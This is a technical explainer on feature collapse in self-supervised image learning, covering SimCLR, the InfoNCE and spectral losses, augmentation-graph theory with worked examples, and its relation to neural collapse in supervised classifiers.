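# Feature Collapse in Self-Supervised Learning: Augmentation Invariance, Neural Collapse and the Loss of Class Features

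## What is a self-supervised network trained to do, and what does "collapse" mean?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. An ordinary image classifier learns from labels that people have given each photograph, such as "dog" or "cat". A self-supervised network learns from a pretext task, whose answers come from the data itself. In the most common pretext task for images, a program makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, and training adjusts the network until it produces nearly the same output for both. This output, called the representation, is a list of numbers that engineers then use for a downstream task, usually classification.

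Feature collapse is one way this training loses information. A network that learns to give altered copies of one photograph the same representation may also give different photographs the same representation. If those photographs differ in something a later classifier needs, such as the breed of a dog, the classifier can't tell them apart.

### One photograph through the pipeline

The usual reference point is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google Research built mostly from existing parts in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Newer methods have overtaken it, but *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still uses it as the main example because so many later algorithms start from it.

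SimCLR applies a random alteration, or augmentation, to a photograph by cropping a region and stretching it back to full size, sometimes flipping it, distorting the colours and blurring the result. Doing this twice to the same photograph gives two views, which form a positive pair. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, one view might show the dog's head with a blue tint and the other a blurry flank and some grass.

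Each view then passes through the encoder. In the standard set-up, this is a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, which turns the view into 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projector, turns those into 128 numbers. The training loss, the quantity that training is meant to lower, is computed only from these 128 numbers. After training, engineers discard the projector and keep the encoder, because later classifiers work better with the encoder's output than with the projector's.

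To find out what the encoder's output contains, researchers freeze the encoder and use labels to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. The probe can only compute weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers, so it does well only if the encoder already separates the classes in a simple way. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear probe on SimCLR's ResNet-50 correctly classified 69.3% of test images. With an encoder four times as wide, a probe reached 76.5%, the same as a normal-width ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start.

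### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR's loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for networks that pick the true continuation of a signal, such as a speech recording, from among decoys. In SimCLR the network has to pick a view's partner from among other views. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views. For view $i$ with partner $j$, the loss is

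$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the projector's output for view $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. The numerator is the true partner's score. The denominator is the sum of the scores of all the other views in the batch, which are the partner and $2(N-1)$ views of other photographs, called negatives. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and the loss approaches zero as this probability approaches one. A network that guessed evenly among 511 candidates would have a loss of log 511, or about 6.2.

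The temperature $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity matter. If a view has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 with a negative, the partner's score is about twice the negative's at a temperature of 0.5, and about 55 times as large at 0.1. So at a low temperature, the few negatives most similar to the view dominate the denominator. When Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet peaked at 64.4% at 0.1, and fell to 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

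Splitting the logarithm gives two terms:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)$$

The first term is lowest when partners have identical representations, which is called perfect alignment if it holds for every positive pair. The second term is lowest when the views lie far apart. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) replaced the second term with several alternatives and found little difference in probe accuracy, provided the projector was deep enough. So the exact formula seems to matter less than having one term that pulls partners together and another that keeps everything else apart.

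Van den Oord and colleagues showed that lowering the InfoNCE loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things compared, meaning how much knowing one tells you about the other. Several groups then used this result to explain why contrastive learning works. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) weakens that explanation. It shows that InfoNCE is not a consistent estimator of mutual information (its estimate need not settle on the true value) and that it bounds a different quantity. A corrected loss estimated mutual information much better, but its representations were no better for self-supervised learning.

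### Two other pretext tasks, and how to score all three

Matching views is a contrastive task. Instance classification instead treats every training image as its own class. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) applied this to ImageNet in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, which raised the number of classes from 1,000 to 1.2 million. To keep the computation manageable, they compared each image with stored representations of a random sample of the other images. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Parametric Instance Classification for Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning*, returned to an ordinary classifier with one weight vector per image and matched SimCLR's performance.

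The barest version is DIET, which Balestriero (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning on a DIET*, proposed. The label of image number $n$ is simply $n$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_n) = \mathrm{ClassificationLoss}(W f(x_n),\, n)$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $W$ a linear layer with one output per training image. DIET has no projector and never compares two views directly. Still, every new view of image $n$ carries the same label, so training draws all of them towards the same weight vector, and positive pairs end up close together anyway. A linear probe on the result reached 71.4% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an argument for better theory in the field, put the kinship with InfoNCE this way: DIET computes its loss over the whole dataset, InfoNCE over one batch.

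Another approach is to train a network to predict how an image was transformed. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to identify the angle. They reasoned that a network can hardly tell that a dog is upside down without picking out its head and legs. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they took the first two blocks of a three-block network trained on rotations, froze them, and trained only the last block with labels. This network reached 91.2% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same network trained with labels throughout. Matching views pushes the output to stay the same however a program has altered the image, whereas rotation prediction forces the output to change with the rotation, so the network has to retain information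 about orientation.

Pretext training accuracy is the share of training views on which a network solves its pretext task. What counts as a solution and the accuracy of random guessing both depend on the task.

| Pretext task | A view counts as solved when | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive matching, batch of 256 images | its partner is the most similar of the 511 other views | 1 in 511 |
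| Instance classification on CIFAR-10 | the highest of 50,000 outputs is the index of its source image | 1 in 50,000 |
| Rotation prediction, four angles | the highest of four outputs is the true angle | 1 in 4 |

The 511 candidates come from a batch of 256 images, which makes 512 views. Each view has one partner and 510 negatives. SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images gives 8,191 candidates, which makes the task harder for the same network. Contrastive accuracies are therefore comparable only when the number of candidates is the same. Accuracy also can't always reach 100%. Gidaris and colleagues pointed out that a network can't tell how far an image has been rotated if the image shows only round objects.

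### The many things called collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several different events, some of them harmful and some welcome.

Complete collapse means that every input receives the same representation. Such a network has perfect alignment but is useless. The spreading term in InfoNCE prevents complete collapse. Methods without negatives need another safeguard, such as a small extra network on one branch and no training signal through the other.

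Dimensional collapse is milder than complete collapse because the representations still differ from one another, but only along a few of the available dimensions. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) distinguished the two in methods without negatives. Dimensional collapse can also occur in methods with negatives. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that some of the projector's 128 output dimensions had almost no variation. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), this happens after the projector, not before it. With batches of one or two images, the established methods that *IConE* (2026) used for comparison still showed near-complete dimensional collapse.

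Neural collapse occurs in supervised training. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) described it in classifiers that keep training after they classify all their training images correctly. The samples of each class converge to one point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. This often does no harm and may help. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) strictly distinguishes neural collapse from model collapse, in which generative models degrade when they train on the output of earlier models.

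Class collapse is the loss of finer distinctions within a labelled class. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, use the example of dogs and cats that may or may not be fluffy. If the only labels are "dog" and "cat", and training pulls all dogs together, the representation may stop separating fluffy dogs from the rest. They formally define class collapse as the case where no linear classifier on the representations can predict the subclass better than a coin toss.

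Feature suppression can occur without labels. Two views usually share several features that a network could use to match them, and an easily learned one can keep the network from learning another. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) gives colour and shape as a typical pair, colour being the simpler. Chen, Luo and Li produced the effect deliberately by putting two handwritten digits on one canvas, keeping the first at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarging the second. When both were the same size, a linear probe on SimCLR's representation read the first digit correctly 98.7% of the time. When the second was 80 by 80 pixels, accuracy on the first fell to 20.3%, barely above the 16.5% of an untrained network. A supervised network stayed at about 99% throughout.

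Feature collapse here means that a network loses input features because training maps inputs that differ in those features to the same representation. This can happen even when the network avoids complete collapse and uses all its dimensions. The loss comes from training pulling inputs together, so unlike feature suppression, it does not require an easier feature to crowd out a harder one.

The phrase "feature collapse" also has a nearly opposite meaning. Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023), in *Feature Collapse*, use it for the case where parts of an input that play the same role in a task receive the same representation. They illustrate this with two patches of grass, though their experiments use words, in artificial sentences where "butter" and "cheese" are interchangeable as dairy products. In these experiments, collapse went along with better classification. In one test with few training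 sentences and realistic word frequencies, a network whose features did not collapse properly classified only 45% of new sentences correctly. Adding a normalisation step restored the collapse and raised accuracy to 100%. More recently, *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) uses the phrase in a third sense, for a network whose outputs for different stretches of a signal become too similar.

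### Invariance as an aim and as a loss

View-matching training is meant to make the representation ignore the augmentations, a property researchers call invariance, and it works up to a point. Crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about objects such as dogs. Colour distortion removes this shortcut. When Chen and colleagues raised its strength in steps from one eighth to full, the linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network given the same augmentations got slightly worse.

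But a representation that ignores colour can't be used to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones. Chen and colleagues suspected that their loss removes such information, including the colour and orientation of objects. Jing and colleagues proved a simple version of this for a one-layer linear network, whose weights shrink towards zero in the directions where augmentations vary the input more than the data do. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) argues that the projector destroys information along exactly the directions in which augmentations move an image, and describes a trade-off between the invariance that the pretext task requires and the detail that later tasks need. The pretext task contains no information about those later tasks, so ignoring colour lowers the loss by the same amount whether the images will later be sorted by species or by ripeness.

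## Why does an expressive network give samples that share an augmentation the same representation?

Random cropping can turn two different photographs into almost the same picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos Is a Ladder*, show photographs of two cars whose crops contain little besides a wheel. If both cars can produce exactly the same crop, the network has to give that crop one output, because it receives only the crop. Training pulls this output towards the outputs for other views of both cars. This can draw the two cars' representations together, even though the pretext task never treats the cars as a positive pair.

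A network that matched every pair of views completely would give the two cars identical representations. Whether the loss rewards complete matching depends largely on how many output dimensions the network has.

### The chain argument

Suppose images a and b can both produce a view v. Every view of a can form a positive pair with v, so under perfect alignment every view of a has the same representation as v. The same is true of b, so all views of both images have the same representation. If b also shares a view with a third image, that image's views have this representation too, even if it has no view in common with a. Wang and colleagues used this argument to prove that, under perfect alignment, all images in a class have the same representation if chains of shared views connect them.

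These chains can be drawn as an augmentation graph, whose nodes are views and whose lines join any two views that the same image can produce. Perfect alignment requires the same output at both ends of every line, so all views in a connected part of the graph, called a component, must share one output. A perfectly aligned network can therefore have at most as many different outputs as the graph has components. An expressive network can match every pair, whereas a less flexible one might be unable to match some pairs without disturbing others.

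Real networks only approximate perfect alignment. If the representations of two views joined by one line are at most ε apart, those of two views joined by a chain of ten lines can be up to 10ε apart. For ε = 0.05 that is 0.5, on a sphere where the greatest possible distance is 2. Near-perfect alignment therefore keeps immediate neighbours close but allows the ends of a long chain to be farther apart.

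The argument also assumes alignment, although InfoNCE's other term pushes views apart. A network can satisfy both terms by giving each image its own point, far from the rest, when no two images share a view. If some do, the two terms conflict, and the outcome depends on the whole loss.

### What the losses ask for

Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, worked out which similarity scores would minimise InfoNCE if the network could output any scores at all. Draw an image at random and make two views of it. Let $p_+(x,x')$ be the probability that the two views are $x$ and $x'$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that a single random view is $x$. The best scores satisfy

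$$\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z,z')}{\tau} = \log\frac{p_+(x,x')}{p(x)\,p(x')} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for all views in one component. The fraction compares how often two views occur as partners with how often they would occur together if someone drew them independently. A ratio of 2 means that they are partners twice as often as chance would make them, and a ratio of 0 means that no image produces both. This ratio is exactly the evidence a perfect guesser would use to pick out a view's partner.

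At the optimum, similarity between representations is therefore a matter of degree. Two views should have the same representation only if they have the same ratio, up to a constant factor, with every other view, and sharing one neighbour doesn't guarantee that. In *Understanding InfoNCE*, Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025) also derived this ratio by finding where the average gradient of the loss vanishes. They then tested it on synthetic data with three features that augmentation could turn into one another with known probabilities. For each pair of features, they compared the predicted share of the softmax, which is the fraction inside InfoNCE's logarithm, with the share that the trained network produced. The measured shares differed, ranging from 0.00087 to 0.00115, and the average error for each feature was at most 0.00003. If the chain argument were right, the network would have merged all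 three features, because any of them could become any other, and the nine shares would have been equal.

A loss designed around the augmentation graph shows more clearly what a limited number of dimensions does. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

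where $x$ and $x^+$ are partners, and $x$ and $x^-$ are independent random views. The first term rewards a large product between partners, and the second penalises any product, positive or negative, between unrelated views. HaoChen and colleagues found that linear probes on the resulting representations matched or beat several strong methods on standard image datasets, so the loss is more than a theorist's toy. With enough dimensions, its optimum makes the product of two representations equal to the ratio above, without the logarithm.

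With fewer dimensions the network can only approximate those ratios, and HaoChen and colleagues proved which approximation wins. Give each pair of views the weight $w_{xx'} = p_+(x,x')$, and let $w_x$ be the total weight at view $x$, which is just $p(x)$. The normalised augmentation graph is the matrix with entries

$$\bar{A}_{xx'} = \frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}}$$

An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to each view so that multiplying by the matrix scales every number by the same factor. This factor is the eigenvalue, which here lies between 0 and 1. A network with $k$ output dimensions minimises the spectral loss by using the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, up to a rescaling of each view's representation and a rotation.

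A coordinate's eigenvalue measures how well it satisfies the pretext task. Johnson and colleagues showed that if a coordinate has eigenvalue λ and its average square is 1, its average squared difference between partners is 2 − 2λ. Coordinates with eigenvalue 1 therefore never differ between partners, so they are constant on each component, and there is one for each component. Coordinates with smaller eigenvalues vary inside a component. An optimal network uses all the constant coordinates before it uses any varying ones.

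### Four images and six views

We can check this by hand with a small example. Images a, b, c and d are equally likely, and each has two possible views, both with probability 1/2.

| Image | Its views |
|---|---|
| a | 1 and 2 |
| b | 2 and 3 |
| c | 4 and 5 |
| d | 5 and 6 |

Images a and b share view 2, and c and d share view 5. The graph has two components, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. No image produces both view 1 and view 3, but both views are connected to view 2. Perfect alignment would therefore give a and b one representation, and c and d another.

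The program picks image a a quarter of the time, and then makes view 1 followed by view 2 a quarter of the time, so the pair has weight 1/16. View 1 has probability 1/8. View 2 has probability 1/4, because two images produce it. The normalised entry for views 1 and 2 is 1/16 divided by the square root of 1/32, or about 0.354. Filling in the rest gives this matrix for the first component:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.354 & 0 \\ 0.354 & 0.5 & 0.354 \\ 0 & 0.354 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

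Its eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and 0. The second component has the same matrix, so the full graph has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

A network with two output dimensions uses the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. It maps views 1, 2 and 3 to (1.41, 0) and views 4, 5 and 6 to (0, 1.41), up to a rotation. The outputs within each group are identical, so no classifier that reads them can tell a from b.

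With four dimensions, the network also uses the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.5. Two of its dimensions now serve the first component. In those two, view 1 lies at (1.41, 1.41), view 2 at (1.41, 0) and view 3 at (1.41, −1.41). The products of these points reproduce the target ratios exactly:

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| View 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| View 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

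A network with four dimensions can still produce the merged arrangement, but that arrangement has a loss of −2, while the separated one has a loss of −2.5. In the separated arrangement, averaging over views puts image a at (1.41, 0.71) and image b at (1.41, −0.71), which a linear probe can separate. Views 1 and 3 get different representations because they are only ever negatives for each other, and the loss pushes negatives apart where the representation space allows it.

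With three dimensions, the two eigenvalues of 0.5 tie for the last dimension. The network can use that dimension to separate a from b, to separate c from d, or to do some of each, and the loss is the same in every case.

InfoNCE behaves in a similar way, although cosine similarity stops it from reaching its target. The target for views 1 and 3 is minus infinity, the logarithm of their ratio of 0, and no cosine goes below −1. Merging the views still isn't optimal. Suppose the temperature is 0.1, there are very many negatives, and the views start merged, with the two components at opposite points of the sphere. If views 1 and 3 then turn 20 degrees away from view 2 in opposite directions, the loss falls by about 0.06. The turn weakens the match between views 1 and 2 and between views 2 and 3, but half of all positive pairs in this example are the same view drawn twice, and these still match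 perfectly. Moving views 1 and 3 apart lowers the loss by more than the weaker matches raise it.

The chain argument is valid, but its premise fails here. Overlap between the augmentations of two images makes their representations more similar, but a network with spare capacity will keep them somewhat apart because that lowers the loss. The representations become identical only if the network is limited in some other way, such as having too few dimensions for anything beyond one constant coordinate per component.

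Adding a fifth image shows that exact merging is fragile. Let image e produce views 3 and 4, again with probability 1/2 each, and make all five images equally likely. The graph now has a single component, so perfect alignment would give every image the same representation. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.90, 0.65, 0.35, 0.10 and 0. A network with two dimensions uses the first two eigenvectors, and its second coordinate runs from 1.35 at view 1 through 1.09, 0.42, −0.42 and −1.09 to −1.35 at view 6. This coordinate is positive for views 1 to 3 and negative for views 4 to 6, so if a and b are dogs and c and d are cats, a linear probe can still separate them. Image e makes the separation less precise, since views 3 and 4 now lie fairly close together, but it doesn't cause the total merger expected from the chain argument.

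Near merging depends on which coordinates the network's output has room for. Johnson and colleagues proved that keeping the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues is the best choice, in the worst case, for predicting any label that rarely differs between partners. The remaining coordinates are lost. When they sampled pixels from handwritten digits as an augmentation, weaker augmentations gave eigenvalues closer to 1. The graph then consists of many nearly separate pieces, and the output may not have room for all the coordinates with large eigenvalues. With stronger augmentations the eigenvalues fall off faster, so the network keeps fewer distinctions that vary between partners.

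Training may also stop short of the optimum. In *Dynamics Over Landscape*, Calder and Lee (2026) studied networks that map all their data onto a few symmetrically placed points, with every view of an image on the same point. They proved that such a network is at a strict local minimum of SimCLR's loss, apart from rotations of the whole arrangement. Their calculation moves each cluster as a block, so it doesn't show that splitting a cluster would raise the loss, and in the four-image example splitting lowers it. They conclude that the course of training explains the clusters better than the loss does. In their experiments on synthetic shapes, images, text and solutions of differential equations, clusters separated after a sharp rise in how strongly training updates tied together points in the same cluster, relative to points in different clusters.

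### Augmentation overlap theory

Pulling overlapping images together helps a classifier only if those images mostly belong to the same class. Earlier theories of contrastive learning avoided this requirement by assuming that two views of the same image are independent given its class. Under this assumption, two crops of one dog would be no more alike than crops of two different dogs. Wang and colleagues replaced the assumption with chains of shared views, and *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) extended the result. Both papers use a graph whose nodes are images and join two images when they can produce the same view, which gives the same chains as before.

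The 2025 version makes three assumptions. Augmentation rarely changes the class, so that two partners have different labels with probability at most α. Within each class, chains of shared views connect all the images. Finally, partners lie at most a distance ε apart after training. Under these assumptions, the loss of a simple classifier satisfies

$$L_{\text{class}} \le L_{\text{contrast}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

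and

$$L_{\text{class}} \ge L_{\text{contrast}} - 2D\varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}D^2\varepsilon^2 - 4\sqrt{\alpha} - \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Here $D$ measures how many links it takes to cross the graph of a class, and $M$ is the number of negatives. The classifier compares each representation with the average representation of each class. Both losses use averages where InfoNCE and the usual classification loss use sums, so their scale doesn't depend on the number of negatives or classes. The bounds apply to the classification loss, not the classifier's error rate, though a low enough loss implies few mistakes.

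The term $D\varepsilon$ extends the chain argument to imperfect alignment, where a class is compact if its chains are short and its partners lie close together. If partners coincide exactly, no augmentation changes the class, and the number of negatives grows without limit, all the extra terms vanish. The contrastive loss then equals the classification loss, which the network never trained on. This limiting case is more useful for explanation than prediction, because the bounds loosen quickly. On this scale, a classifier that guesses has a loss of 0, and the best possible loss with ten classes is about −0.93. With 510 negatives, the last term is 0.12. If one pair in a hundred crosses a class boundary, the α term adds 0.4. A class that takes three links to cross, with partners 0.1 apart, adds 0.6. These terms add up to more than 1, and since the contrastive loss can't fall below −1, the upper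 bound then permits a classifier that does no better than guessing.

The 2022 version assumed instead that a network that minimises InfoNCE aligns every positive pair perfectly. The four-image example contradicts this assumption because turning views 1 and 3 away from view 2 lowers the loss. Allowing a gap of ε within positive pairs repairs the theorem but introduces the loose terms.

HaoChen and colleagues prove a bound that does not require partners to have the same representation. For a network that minimises the spectral loss, the error rate of a linear probe is at most β/ρ², up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here β is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only one view, and it is small when classes rarely share views. The value of ρ depends on how well the graph can be cut into half as many pieces as the network has output dimensions. Each piece has some share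 of its weight on lines leaving it, and ρ is the smallest value that the largest of these shares can take over all such cuts. Dense connections within classes raise ρ and so improve the bound.

In the four-image example, a and b are in one class and c and d in another. No view belongs to both classes, so β is 0. With six dimensions, the bound requires three pieces, which means breaking up a component, and ρ is 0.5, so the bound guarantees zero error. With four dimensions, it requires only two pieces, the components themselves, so ρ is 0 and the bound becomes 0/0, even though the four-dimensional representation separates the two classes perfectly. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection for the general case and offer their own bounds to avoid it. HaoChen and colleagues' bound has an advantage where classes split into subgroups such as breeds. It lets each subgroup form its own component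 if there are enough dimensions for all of them, while Zhang and colleagues' theory requires one connected graph per class.

Overlap between classes is harmful in a way that overlap within a class is not. If a dog and a cat can both yield the same patch of grey fur, it is impossible to tell from the patch which animal it came from, and training pulls the other views of both animals towards it. The fifth image in the example was a mild case, with one bridge between two well-connected groups. More bridges bring the second eigenvalue closer to those below it, until coordinates unrelated to the classes replace the corresponding coordinate in the output.

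Stronger augmentations produce more of both kinds of overlap. Zhang and colleagues worked out how this happens for points scattered around class centres on a sphere, where augmentation shifts each point by random noise of strength $r$. When the noise is weak, no two points share a view. As the noise grows, chains form, then connect the points within each class, and eventually link one class to another. In a test with two classes around opposite poles, accuracy was highest at $r$ = 0.5, where every point lay within two links of a central point of its class and no link joined the two classes. Stronger noise connected the classes, and accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

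In this model, the noise needed to connect a class grows with the number of input dimensions and shrinks with the number of samples. Images have thousands of dimensions, and noise strong enough to connect images of the same class would also make them unrecognisable. Zhang and colleagues think this is why contrastive methods use random crops and colour changes, which alter many pixels at once but usually leave the subject recognisable.

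### Do real images overlap?

The direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who took a random set of CIFAR-10 test images and made 20 random crops of each at three cropping strengths. For each strength, they linked two images when their closest crops had nearly the same representation. They also trained a network at each strength and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on its output.

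| Share of the image that each crop keeps | Accuracy | Links between images |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 25% | very few |
| 8% to 100% | 75% | 96.4% join images of the same class |
| 1% to 3% | 29% | 87.6% join images of different classes |

Accuracy is highest where there are many links and they mostly join samples of the same class, as the theory predicts. With the smallest crops, the links are hardly better than random pairs, about 90% of which would join different classes if there are ten classes of equal size.

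The experiment is limited evidence of overlap in the strict sense, because it links two crops when a trained network gives them similar representations, even if the crops aren't identical. A trained network already groups images partly by subject, so part of the 96.4% may reflect what the network had learned rather than the effect of cropping. The share of links within classes also doesn't show that the links connect a whole class, which the bounds require. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions hold only approximately on real data, and they rely on networks to treat similar inputs similarly.

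Different images seem to rarely produce exactly the same view. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained a network to identify which of the 5,000 training images in one CIFAR-10 class a view came from. They then tested it on new views of the same images and repeated the experiment for all ten classes. With SimCLR's standard augmentations, and with weaker versions of them, the network identified the right image more than 99.5% of the time. If two images often produced the same view, the network would have to guess between them and could not be this accurate.

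Saunshi and colleagues also proved that if a classifier can trace views to their source image with an error rate of τ, then the $(d+1)$-th largest eigenvalue of the normalised graph is at least $1 - 2\tau/(1 - d/N)$, where $N$ is the number of images. With an error of 0.5%, 5,000 images and 128 dimensions, the top 129 eigenvalues are all about 0.99 or higher. In the four-image example, the eigenvalues dropped from 1 to 0.5 after the second, which determined exactly what a two-dimensional network should keep. Here there is no such drop after the 128th eigenvalue to determine what a 128-dimensional network should keep. Thousands of coordinates may be nearly tied, and many of them may have nothing to do with the class.

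HaoChen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that the graph of any actual dataset is "nearly empty", but their theory is about the graph of all the images that could occur. That graph contains many similar photographs, so a chain can pass through images of dogs that aren't in the training set. Saunshi and colleagues' experiment covers 5,000 images at a time, so it provides little evidence about that larger graph. But a network trained on a finite dataset can benefit from links outside that dataset only by giving nearly identical crops nearly the same representation, whether or not they ever appear in the dataset as a single view.

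A flexible network can give every image in a chain of shared views the same representation, but it can also tell apart two wheels that differ in a few pixels, and doing so lowers the InfoNCE loss when the wheels belong to different cars in the training set. Where no two images share a view, the chains break, and the loss no longer determines which images get similar representations.

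## How is this merging related to neural collapse?

Networks trained on labels also merge inputs, through the neural collapse that occurs late in training. How closely the merging in self-supervised networks resembles neural collapse depends on what counts as a class. A class may be one image with all its views, a chain of images linked by shared views, or all images rotated by the same angle.

### Neural collapse in supervised classifiers

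Papyan, Han and Donoho reported neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 image classifiers, combining three network designs, seven datasets and many learning rates. Training ran for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data), long after the networks had learned to classify nearly every training image correctly. They call this last stretch the terminal phase, which starts when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. They set these thresholds below 100% because wrong labels in the datasets can keep a network from reaching 100%.

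They passed the training images through the network at intervals and recorded the last-layer features, the numbers that the final linear classifier takes as input. Let $C$ be the number of classes, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the average of all the class means, and $w_c$ the classifier's weight vector for class $c$. Four properties emerged as training went on.

| Property | What happens | What they measured |
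|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | The features of each class converge to $\mu_c$ | $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, which falls towards 0 |
| Simplex arrangement | The vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$ | The variation in their lengths, and the average gap between their cosines and $-1/(C-1)$ |
| Self-duality | Each $w_c$ lines up with $\mu_c - \mu_G$ | The distance between the two sets of vectors after rescaling |
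| Nearest-centre decisions | The classifier picks the class whose mean is closest | The share of test images on which the two rules disagree |

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around $\mu_G$, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. The trace compares the spread within classes with the spread between them.

In a simplex arrangement, the points are equally spaced and as far apart as possible. Three class means lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, four form a tetrahedron, and ten are separated by angles of about 96 degrees. Papyan and colleagues proved that variability collapse and the simplex arrangement together imply the other two properties, provided the final classifier is optimal for the collapsed features.

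The measurements kept moving towards these limits after the training error reached zero. During this time, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points, though it fell for two of the three ImageNet networks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes settings in which more collapse was associated with worse features for other tasks.

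Kothapalli's review *Neural Collapse* (2022) links the phenomenon to networks expressive enough to fit the whole training set. Augmentation can prevent such a fit, and Papyan and colleagues did not use it. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compares two copies of a large ImageNet classifier, one trained on randomly flipped images. The flips kept that copy below 100% training accuracy, and it did not show neural collapse.

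### CDNV, a measure of the spread

Class-distance normalised variance, or CDNV, is a simpler measure of variability collapse. For two classes with samples $S_i$ and $S_j$,

$$V(S_i, S_j) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S_i) + \mathrm{Var}(S_j)}{2\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average squared distance of a class's features from their mean. If that average is 1 in both classes and the means are 2 apart, the CDNV is 2/8, or 0.25. Moving the means to 4 apart cuts it to about 0.06, and complete collapse makes it 0. Some papers leave out the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every value.

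The formula works for any two groups of inputs, including groups not used in training, so it suits self-supervised networks. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) compared it with Papyan and colleagues' trace on supervised networks and found that the two behave in essentially the same way.

*Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats nearest-centre accuracy, the share of samples that lie closer to their own class mean than to any other, as a weaker notion of neural collapse. This accuracy can reach 100% even when the samples in every class are widely spread, provided the class means are far enough apart.

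### Each image as its own class

In instance classification, neural collapse means that all views of an image converge to one point (perfect alignment) and that the image's weight vector lines up with that point. Contrastive matching has no weight vectors, but the representation of the other view plays the same role in the loss. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) lists contrastive learning among the tasks in which each training example acts as a class.

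All the spread within such a class comes from augmentation. Without augmentation, each class would have only one member, so variability collapse would hold even in an untrained network.

Neural collapse of this kind merges the views of one image and keeps different images apart, so it conflicts with the merging of two cars that can both produce the same crop of a wheel. A view that two images can produce has two labels, whereas a supervised training image normally has one. In the four-image example, views 2 and 5 each come from two images and make up half of the views the program draws. The best possible network always identifies the source of the other views but is right only half the time on these two, so its pretext training accuracy is 75% and training never reaches the terminal phase. Variability collapse would also put images a and b at the same point, because they share view 2, but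 the simplex arrangement would put them as far apart as any other pair.

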